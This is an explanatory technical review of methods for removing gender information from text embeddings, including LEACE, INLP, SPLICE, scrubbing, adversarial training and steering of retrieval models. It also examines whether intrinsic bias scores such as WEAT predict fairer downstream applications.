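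A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the INLP vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The type of support vector machine that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one non-linear classifier is weak evidence that the information is gone. The neighbour correlation for professions stayed high, falling from 0.852 before debiasing to 0.734 after. Some of this correlation reflects ordinary meaning, because "chemist" should lie near words for other sciences, and if those words originally leaned male, "chemist" will count as male in the test too.

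INLP may also remove more than it needs to. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) replaced the 35 rounds with a single projection along the line between the average male vector and the average female vector. This gave about the same protection against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP had better WEAT scores.

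### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. They showed that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the gender label. This is the same as requiring women's and men's vectors to have the same average, because for each coordinate X_i and group j

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (mean of X_i in group j − overall mean of X_i)

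where Z_j is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. In the four-word example, the neutralised female-leaning words average (0, 0.88, 0.44) and the male-leaning ones (0, 0.44, 0.88). After the projection, both groups average (0, 0.66, 0.66).

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Its average output for a group therefore equals its output for the group's average vector, so two groups with the same average vector also have the same average output. Individual outputs can still vary around that average, but the usual training losses are convex, which means the average penalty for varied outputs is never lower than the penalty for their average. So the predictor would do at least as well by giving everyone that average output, which is a constant guess.

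Many changes to the vectors would satisfy this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance, among all changes that consist of a linear map plus a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

μ is the average of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it has equal spread in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with gender. The formula centres and whitens a vector, picks out the part correlated with gender, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a binary label, only one direction covaries with gender. INLP needs more rounds because the direction that best separates the training data is usually not the line between the two groups' averages, so the averages still differ after the first subtraction.

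On BERT embeddings of the biographies in Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. LEACE also removed fewer dimensions than INLP, most clearly in a test that erased parts of speech (18 categories). It removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

### What a linear guarantee excludes

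Suppose an embedding is a single number, with two women at −2 and 2 and two men at −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so the embedding meets LEACE's condition, and a logistic regression trained on it will give everyone the same probability. But squaring the number gives 4 for both women and 1 for both men, and a neural network can easily learn an equivalent function. The guarantee also covers the loss rather than accuracy, so a hand-picked cut-off at 1.5 would still classify three of the four people correctly.

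The same problem arises when other software processes the vectors further, because most layers that an engineer might add on top of an embedding are non-linear. Belrose and colleagues note that even stacking two linear classifiers can break the protection, because the first converts its scores into probabilities with a non-linear function. To use LEACE inside a language model, they apply it to every layer in turn, fitting it each time to the output of the layers already erased. They tested this procedure on parts of speech, not on gender.

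The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, so the two averages will differ slightly on new vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of labelled examples. A company whose embeddings have many dimensions and who has few labelled examples should therefore expect a linear classifier to recover some gender information.

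A more serious gap for hiring is that the guarantee applies to the whole population, not to each occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender could be undetectable across a dataset but detectable among nurses. In their experiments on classifying people, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen occupation or other task category. He and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable when a binary task and a binary attribute are associated. If linear erasure succeeds for the whole population and the vectors still carry a linear signal about the task, a linear predictor can recover some of the attribute within at least one task group.

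Suppose that nine of ten women are nurses and one is an engineer, and that nine of ten men are engineers and one is a nurse. Each person's embedding has two numbers, n and g. n is 1 for a nurse and 0 for an engineer, and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The only linear combinations of n and g with the same average for women and men are n − 0.4g and its multiples.

| Person | n − 0.4g |
|---|---|
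| Male nurse | 1.4 |
| Female nurse | 0.6 |
| Male engineer | 0.4 |
| Female engineer | −0.4 |

Women and men both average 0.5, as the guarantee requires, but among the nurses alone, the number separates men from women perfectly. The comparison among nurses is the one that matters, because an employer compares applicants for the same job.

The effect may explain one result for LEACE. On Bias in Bios, erasure cut the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, averaged over professions as a root mean square. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The gap is measured within each profession, so the refitted classifier could have been using gender information that survived within professions, though they didn't test this.

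He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each task group. By design, it leaves the overall association between task and attribute in place, so someone who sees only the erased vectors could still guess that a nurse is probably a woman. They tested LEACE and TC-LEACE on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. In the photographs, information about the erased attribute survived LEACE within task groups for all four vision models. The proof applies equally to text embeddings, but how much information survives in them is unknown.

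### Keeping task-relevant information

Linear erasure can also remove things an application needs. A language model should stop assuming that a plumber is a man, but it should still know that a waitress is a woman. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE for this purpose. Their projection P, called SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), must satisfy

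P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

where Σ_xz is the covariance of the vectors with the attribute to be removed, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the information to be kept. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE changes the vectors least.

They tested it on the last layer of three Llama language models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is in fact. The table shows the number by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

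| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model. But preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve the model's behaviour, since under SPLICE the factual effect grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% in Llama 3.

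For many companies, the choice between the two methods won't matter. Holstege and colleagues proved that any two projections that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions if an engineer trains a new linear classifier on the erased vectors without penalizing large weights. SPLICE can help only when the classifier stays fixed, as in a language model, or when training includes such a penalty. It also doesn't solve the problem within occupations, because He and colleagues' proof applies to SPLICE too.

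### Non-linear erasure

Erasure stops every possible predictor only if the erased vectors are statistically independent of gender, which means that women's and men's vectors have the same distribution, not just the same average. The one-number example above doesn't meet this condition, because the values are −2 and 2 for women and −1 and 1 for men.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), still uses a simple projection, but searches for one that makes the two distributions as similar as possible, measured by a distance that is zero only when they are identical. The engineer decides how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more gender information but also more of everything else. Since the search is approximate and can leave the averages slightly different, one version applies a form of LEACE first.

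Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a series of neural networks to transform the vectors step by step. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n examples as

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

K holds the similarity between every pair of vectors, L holds the similarity between every pair of gender labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is high when people of the same gender tend to have similar vectors. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero only if vectors and gender are independent.

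Some earlier non-linear methods mapped the vectors into a much larger space and did linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this only protects against linear predictors in that space. On Bias in Bios, the best of the earlier methods they tested still left non-linear classifiers able to predict gender 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance, depending on the set-up. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to about chance.

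Obliviator loses a good deal of information about people's professions when it erases gender, and a newer method loses less. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each vector x into an erased vector z, and a second network to rebuild x from z and the person's gender, so z doesn't need to contain gender. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and gender. The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without profession labels, which the new method doesn't use.

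| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Chance is around 56%, so the Llama vectors still leak some gender at this setting.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of gender, then z contains no gender information and keeps everything else. Training only approximates both conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which isn't true of biographies. A vector that reliably identifies nurses also carries some information about gender, because most nurses are women. Any method that erases gender completely must therefore lose some information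 about professions.

The accuracies in the table show that the trained classifiers could recover little or no gender information, but not that every possible classifier would fail. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every non-linear predictor without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, since a vector could in principle hold an attribute in encrypted form. Embedding models have no obvious reason to encode gender that way, so the conjecture limits what anyone can prove more than what works in practice. The vectors in these comparisons also came from inside general language models, so the results may not apply to the embedding models that companies sell for search.

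## How are sentence and search embedding models debiased?

Hard debiasing relies on a finite vocabulary. An engineer can decide which words should be neutral, correct each vector once and store the result. A model that embeds whole texts produces a new vector for every text it receives, so there is no list to correct. Engineers instead have to change the text, the training, the output vectors or the model's internal calculations while it runs. Their choice depends on how much access they have to the model. A company that uses OpenAI's embedding models, for example, sends in text and gets back vectors, but can't change the model's weights.

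### Why word lists don't carry over to sentences

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes where hard debiasing fails for sentences. Equalising requires both members of each gendered pair, and nobody can collect every sentence that contains "man" together with its counterpart for "woman". Neutralising requires a list of the sentences that should have no gender, which would include "I am a doctor" but not "she gave birth to me". That list can't be completed because the number of possible sentences is unlimited.

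Liang and colleagues tried debiasing the vector of each word in a sentence and averaging the results, but with BERT this did not produce debiased sentence vectors. The average absolute value of six SEAT scores was 0.354 for BERT's ordinary sentence vectors and 0.861 for the averages of debiased word vectors. They give no score for averages of the original word vectors, so some of the increase may come from the averaging.

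### Scrubbing

Scrubbing removes explicit gender markers from a text before the model embeds it. Software deletes names, pronouns and titles or replaces gendered words with neutral ones, such as "parent" for "mother" and "firefighter" for "fireman". The method can be used with any embedding model.

Scrubbing also leaves much gender information behind. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on synthetic CVs, with equal numbers of women and men. They trained a small neural network to predict gender from each embedded biography and a few structured fields, such as education and experience. The network was 97% to 99.5% accurate on the original biographies and 75% to 80% accurate on the scrubbed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on scrubbed biographies was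 highest with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The remaining clues probably include word choice and writing style.

Scrubbing gendered words works poorly for general search because some documents are about gender. For example, deleting "women's" from a page about a women's shelter makes the page harder to find.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence about a man or a woman to the training text, so that "the doctor" appears with "she" as often as with "he". Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually continue training an existing model on the augmented text.

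In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) gave BERT extra training on about 3,200 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, plus a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. Before and after this training, they had BERT fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about people who dream of being, for example, an engineer. One pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other before the training, and about 1.06 times as probable afterwards. BERT's accuracy at judging film reviews stayed at about 92%. But the test used the same pronouns and occupations as the training, and it measured the model's word predictions, not its sentence embeddings. Swapping words from a list also produces some unnatural sentences. In one of the paper's examples, "give this guy some tips" becomes "give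 this feminine some tips".

The results on sentence embeddings are worse. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared augmentation with INLP (from the previous section) and Sent-Debias (explained below), which both correct finished vectors. Besides SEAT, it used StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%.

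| Method | BERT, average SEAT | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, average SEAT | GPT-2, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.3% | 0.113 | 62.7% |
| Augmentation | 0.722 | 59.6% | 0.480 | 64.0% |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 0.119 | 60.2% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.4% | 0.251 | 56.1% |

Augmentation raised the SEAT scores of both BERT and GPT-2. The GPT-2 scores are hard to interpret because the original model showed no significant bias on SEAT, and because GPT-2's crowded vectors make such scores unreliable. On BERT, the two methods that correct vectors did better than augmentation. Meade and colleagues suggest that this is because those methods take the more aggressive approach of trying to remove all gender information.

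### A training loss for whole texts

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, combined augmentation with a loss designed for text embeddings. They had ChatGPT and Gemini rewrite news sentences in male, female and neutral versions, then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to minimise

L = L_bias + β L_rep

L_bias measures whether the male and female versions are equally far from the neutral one. L_rep measures how far the neutral version has moved from its original position, and minimizing it keeps the model from losing what it learned before.

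Embeddings can still encode gender when this loss is zero. If the neutral version of a text lies at 0, the male version at −1 and the female version at 1, L_bias is zero, but a classifier can easily tell the male and female versions apart. Deng and colleagues allow this deliberately because they want a text about a father to keep the information that he is a father.

The test used search queries for which gender should make no difference, and measured how far the male share of the results was from 50%, averaged over seven topics. BERT's gap was 16 percentage points before debiasing. It fell to 11 with Gemini's rewrites and 13 with ChatGPT's, but grew to 29 with ordinary word-list swaps. RoBERTa's gap fell from 16 points to 10 with Gemini's rewrites and 9 with ChatGPT's, and stayed at 16 with word-list swaps.

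Deng and colleagues also report that BERT's average on four language tasks rose from 72.0 to 76.6 with the Gemini data. The whole gain came from one task, and the average of the other three stayed at 83.3. The method seems to preserve the model's abilities, but there is little evidence that it improves them.

### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a gender predictor to a model and changes the rest of the model until the predictor fails. In the version that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used to score CVs, a shared encoder turns the input into a representation z. One output layer predicts the hiring score from z, and another predicts gender. The joint loss is

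L = L_score + λ L_gender

Simply minimising this loss would make z better at revealing gender. A gradient reversal layer, placed between z and the gender predictor, prevents that. It passes z forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. With learning rate η, the updates are:

- gender predictor: ψ ← ψ − η λ ∂L_gender/∂ψ
- encoder: θ ← θ − η (∂L_score/∂θ − λ ∂L_gender/∂θ)

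The gender predictor therefore keeps getting better at finding gender in z, while the encoder changes in whatever way makes that harder.

Suppose that raising one of the encoder's weights would reduce the score loss at a rate of 0.2 and the gender loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1 and no reversal, the combined gradient is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, so training raises the weight. With the reversal, it is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training lowers the weight and makes the hiring score somewhat less accurate. If λ is 0.2 instead, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so training raises the weight. By choosing λ, the engineer decides how much accuracy to give up to hide gender.

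The encoder can be a separate network that takes the embedding model's output. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys computed all the embeddings in advance and trained a small network on them, so the method also worked with OpenAI's models. Debiasing changes only the network's output, z, so the stored embeddings keep all their gender information. Scores on unscrubbed CVs became fairer, though scrubbing alone improved fairness more. They didn't report whether a new classifier could still recover gender from z.

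### Sent-Debias

Liang and colleagues' own method, Sent-Debias, adapts hard debiasing to sentences:

1. Find sentences that contain gendered words such as "man" or "she". Liang and colleagues used Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* and spoken video reviews.
2. Swap the gendered word to make a second version, and embed both.
3. Subtract each pair's average from its two vectors, run PCA on the results, and keep the first k components, v₁ to v_k.
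4. Subtract those components from the vector h of every new sentence: h_new = h − Σ (h · v_j) v_j

Step 3 averages within each pair, as hard debiasing does, but one formula in the paper instead averages all the male sentences and all the female sentences separately, then subtracts each average from the sentences of that gender. That would remove the gender difference before PCA could find it, so an engineer should check which version their software uses.

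Sent-Debias reduced BERT's average SEAT score from 0.354 to 0.256. Using bland templates such as "This is…" instead of natural sentences reduced it only to 0.298. Accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 92.7% to 89.1%, possibly because the method subtracts gender from every sentence, including those about gender.

Anyone who fine-tunes the model also has to estimate the directions again, and even then the results can be erratic. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to match questions with answers, Sent-Debias moved its score for science and the arts from −0.09 to 0.72.

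These scores also vary between studies. Meade and colleagues ran the same six tests on the same version of BERT as Liang and colleagues, but got 0.620 before any debiasing, compared with Liang and colleagues' 0.354. That difference is larger than the effect of Sent-Debias in either study. The two groups may have extracted the sentence vectors differently.

### Context injection

If embedding models capture the meaning of a text, adding a sentence that says gender is unknown might be enough to remove the bias. Uriot (2024) tested this on 19 models in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*. The texts described a person with one of 48 occupations, and Uriot counted how many were closer to words for the stereotypical gender, such as nurses to female words and electricians to male ones. In the eight models that ranked highest on a standard leaderboard, 94% to 98% of the texts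 matched the stereotype.

Adding "This person's gender is unknown" didn't bring any model close to an even split. In seven models, every occupation was now closer to the female words, which Uriot calls over-compensation. Four of those seven probably placed every occupation closer to the female words even without the added sentence, since their original score of 38% is exactly the share of stereotypically female jobs on the list. Stating a gender worked much better. Adding "This person is a man" moved every occupation to the male side in 11 of the 19 models.

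Uriot also proposes searching twice, first with a female version of the query and then with a male version. The second search continues down the ranking until it reaches the lowest-ranked result of the first. In a toy example, this found all 15 relevant passages. The ordinary search it was compared with returned only ten results, so it had to miss some, and the comparison doesn't show much about how well the idea would work in practice.

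### Fine-tuning a search model

A dense retrieval model embeds queries and documents separately and then compares the vectors, usually by cosine similarity or dot product. This lets a search engine embed millions of documents in advance and embed only the query when a user searches.

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, GTE-base, for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. They used questions that have both male and female answers, such as a request for a famous athlete. They measured bias as the share of results about women minus the share about men, which ranges from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). GTE-base scored −0.25, and six language models answering without any documents scored between −0.51 and −0.67.

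Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the retrieval model to move queries closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. To protect search quality, they either trained only the last few layers or blended the new weights with the old ones. The bias of the whole system rose linearly with the bias of the retrieval model. With three Llama models, the system's bias reached zero when the retrieval model scored between 0.32 and 0.38, so the retrieval model had to favour women to offset the language model's bias.

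Fine-tuning hardly changed search quality. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, the score for the top result (NDCG@1, on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.526 before fine-tuning and between 0.519 and 0.528 after. Kim and colleagues also tried projection and sampling, but fine-tuning preserved quality best. The approach only makes sense for a system with a known language model, because in an ordinary search engine the same retrieval model would favour documents about women.

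### Steering, and where gender enters a search model

Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, without changing its weights. *No Training Wheels* (2025), for example, applies steering to transformer classifiers. It calculates the average difference in activations between two groups and removes that direction from the activations while the model runs. This improved accuracy for the group on which the classifier had been least accurate.

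In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) looked for the best place to intervene. They tested five dense retrieval models on 118 search queries, each with documents in male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise identical. Gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and female versions lower than male ones. To find the cause, they ran a model on two versions of a document, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the relevance score changed.

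The difference was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer. It then passed through a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the models based on DistilBERT, five of the 72 heads were important, all of them in the last two layers. In a fifth model, MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

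The same heads also help match words in the query with words in the document. When Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, the gaps between versions generally shrank, but some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases the neutral word was also in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral version had a legitimate advantage.

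They then steered the models at both points, using 100 documents. Changing the input embeddings shrank the gap between male and female versions whichever way they pushed, which could mean the change merely added noise. Changing the late attention heads worked as intended, favouring female or male versions depending on the direction of the push. The study didn't measure ranking quality. Since the heads also match search terms, steering them could well make results less relevant.

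### The Backpack model

*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) uses a Backpack model, whose design makes gender easier to isolate. The model gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. The researchers compared the sense vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she", picked the two senses in which the paired words' vectors pointed most strongly in opposite directions, and multiplied those senses by a number λ below 1.

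The researchers trained the model on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries, and had it reorder the top 100 results from BM25, a standard keyword search method. The bias measure is the difference between female and male words in the top ten results, averaged over 1,765 queries that don't mention gender. MRR@10 and NDCG@10 measure how high the relevant results appear in the top ten.

| Ranking method | Gender difference | MRR@10 | NDCG@10 |
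|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.062 | 0.194 | 0.241 |
| Backpack, λ = 1 (no debiasing) | 0.064 | 0.334 | 0.402 |
| Backpack, λ = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.325 | 0.395 |

Halving the weights of the two senses cut the gender difference by about 17% and ranking quality by 2% to 3%. BM25 only counts matching words, yet its results were almost as unbalanced as those of the original Backpack model. Much of the imbalance may therefore come from the documents, and reweighting the model can do little about that. Afzali and colleagues scored each query and document together, so their model is not a dense retrieval model and can't embed documents in advance.

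### The access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Text input only | Software that finds gender markers |
| Context injection | Text input only | A suitable sentence to add |
| Sent-Debias | Output vectors | Gendered word pairs and ordinary sentences |
| INLP and LEACE | Output vectors | Texts labelled by gender |
| Adversarial training on stored vectors | Output vectors | Gender labels and task labels |
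| Counterfactual data augmentation | Weights | Training text with genders swapped |
| Deng and colleagues' loss | Weights | Male, female and neutral versions of texts |
| Fine-tuning a retrieval model | Weights | Queries with documents about women and men |
| Steering | Weights and activations | Examples from both groups |
| Backpack reweighting | A model with this architecture | Gendered word pairs |

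Changing a search model's weights usually means embedding the whole document collection again, because old and new vectors aren't comparable. Projection can avoid this. If the search engine ranks by dot product, an engineer can remove the query's components along the gender directions and get the same scores as if they had corrected the documents too, because the documents' components along those directions no longer affect the dot product.

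## Does a lower bias score in the embedding predict a fairer application?

The evidence suggests that lower WEAT scores do not reliably lead to fairer applications. WEAT predicts an application's bias well only in narrow conditions, mainly when both tests use the same words. A company can run WEAT on an embedding model in minutes, but it can't rely on the result to skip the much longer test of the finished application. Two other measurements look more promising: how easily a classifier can recover gender from a model, and whether a search model's top results are about women or men.

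### The first systematic comparison

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that debiasing embeddings makes applications less biased. To test this, they made many versions of the same embeddings, some less biased than the original and some more. They trained an application on each version and compared the application's bias with the embeddings' WEAT score.

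They used two methods, each of which can reduce or increase bias. Dataset balancing changes the training text. To reduce bias, it deletes some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and to increase bias, it deletes some that contradict one. Attract-Repel changes word vectors after training by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

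They left out hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it barely changes which words are neighbours, and they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications. That expectation is doubtful for coreference, since hard debiasing narrowed the WinoBias gap in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The embeddings came from word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. The applications were English coreference resolution, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. For each application, the researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

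Spanish needed new WEAT word lists because almost all the nouns for both science and the arts in the existing translation were grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together in the embedding, whatever they mean.

The results, which they give as scatterplots and descriptions, show no consistent pattern:

- **English coreference:** a moderate positive correlation for word2vec, on both precision and recall, and none for fastText.
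- **English hate speech:** no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was positive with Attract-Repel and negative with dataset balancing, so the same fall in WEAT went with opposite changes in the gap.
- **Spanish hate speech:** no positive correlation for gender, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

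### Using the same words in both tests

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two kinds of test had measured different biases. The WEAT lists covered career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. Moving "algebra" closer to "she" doesn't necessarily change how a system treats "physician" or "secretary".

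They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings, and also ran WEAT with words from the application's test. For WinoBias, the words were its stereotypically male and female jobs, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, the words were those typical of tweets about men, tweets about women, hateful tweets and other tweets.

The table shows the rank correlation between WEAT and the application's gap in F1 score. It is 1 if both measures rank the embeddings in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

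| Application test | Embeddings | Matched words | Career and family | Mathematics and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, harder sentences | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| WinoBias, harder sentences | fastText | 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| WinoBias, easier sentences | word2vec | 0.91 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| WinoBias, easier sentences | fastText | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| English hate speech | word2vec | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
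| English hate speech | fastText | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

For coreference, there was almost no correlation before the words were matched and a strong one afterwards. Matching worked as well for fastText as for word2vec, which counts against Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' suggestion that spelling fragments had weakened the relationship. The moderate correlation they had found for word2vec with the standard lists was not replicated.

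However, the strong correlations are less useful than they look. Katô and Miyao varied both the words that WEAT measured and the words whose associations they strengthened or weakened. In the matched condition, the embeddings therefore differed mainly in the associations that both tests measure. The correlations are good evidence that moving job words relative to "he" and "she" changes a coreference system's errors, but they don't show that WEAT could identify the fairer of two models from different vendors, because those models may differ in many other ways.

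An F1 gap of about 0.1 (10 points on the scale used earlier for WinoBias) also remained when the WEAT score was zero. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias.

Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech detection. This may be because a coreference system links a pronoun to a job word, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

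### Comparing language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 existing language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. One of its intrinsic measures was CEAT, which applies WEAT to words in natural sentences. For gender, the correlation between CEAT and bias was −0.12 for each of two toxicity detection tests, 0.21 for toxicity in generated text and −0.03 for sentiment in generated text.

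They then tried to remove possible causes of the weak results. Replacing CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised the correlation with toxicity in generated text from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlations with the two detection tests rose only to 0.04 and 0.17.

Other corrections had small effects. In a comparison of racial stereotypes, for example, the correlation rose from −0.08 to 0.19 when both tests covered the same groups. This rise could easily be chance, because only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with 12 models a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

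Later work on language models is also divided. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias the same way in the pre-trained model and the prompted task, and found that it did carry over. It suggests that earlier studies may have missed the link because they used different measures. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that status associations in language models do not reliably predict bias in the models' decisions.

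### Measuring how easily gender can be recovered

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) made applications fairer by changing the training data, then checked whether the language model inside had changed too. They used the language model RoBERTa, with Bias in Bios for predicting occupations and WinoBias for coreference.

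Besides CEAT, they used a measure called compression. A classifier learns to predict gender from the model's vectors, using more and more of the data, and the measure is how much its predictions shorten a coded list of the genders:

compression = bits needed without the classifier / bits needed with it

Listing the genders of 1,000 people, half of them women, takes 1,000 bits. If the classifier's predictions reduce this to 250, compression is 4. Higher compression means that gender is easier to recover.

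The last two columns of the table below show how closely the classifier's errors follow stereotypes, measured as the correlation across professions between the gap in true positive rates and the percentage of women. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship. Oversampling repeats biographies, and subsampling drops them, to give each profession equal numbers of women and men. For the final column, the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained a new output layer on the original, unbalanced data.

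| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Errors and stereotypes | Same, with new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to work best, but most of the improvement disappeared with the new output layer. The language model still contained the gender information, and the new layer learned to use it. CEAT didn't reveal this because it barely differed between the four models. Compression was a better warning, since it had fallen only from 4.12 to 3.57. But it isn't a precise guide. Gender was much harder to recover from the scrubbed model than from the subsampled one, yet the two ended up almost equally biased on this measure.

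For coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap, and CEAT for 25%. Much of that 82% may come from whether the models were trained with gender-swapped copies of the data. Those that were had compression of about 1.5 and an F1 gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points. For occupations, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the total gap in true positive rates, but 45% with new output layers.

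Orgad and colleagues also measured compression on the same texts they used to measure the application's bias, but they measured CEAT on general word lists. Using the same texts may therefore explain part of compression's advantage, as it did for Katô and Miyao.

### Why scores and results disagree

An application can learn bias from its own training data, whatever the embeddings contain. In one experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only an output layer to predict occupations. Training that layer on subsampled data reduced the correlation between errors and stereotypes to 0.15. Because RoBERTa did not change, a bias score based on it alone could not have predicted the improvement.

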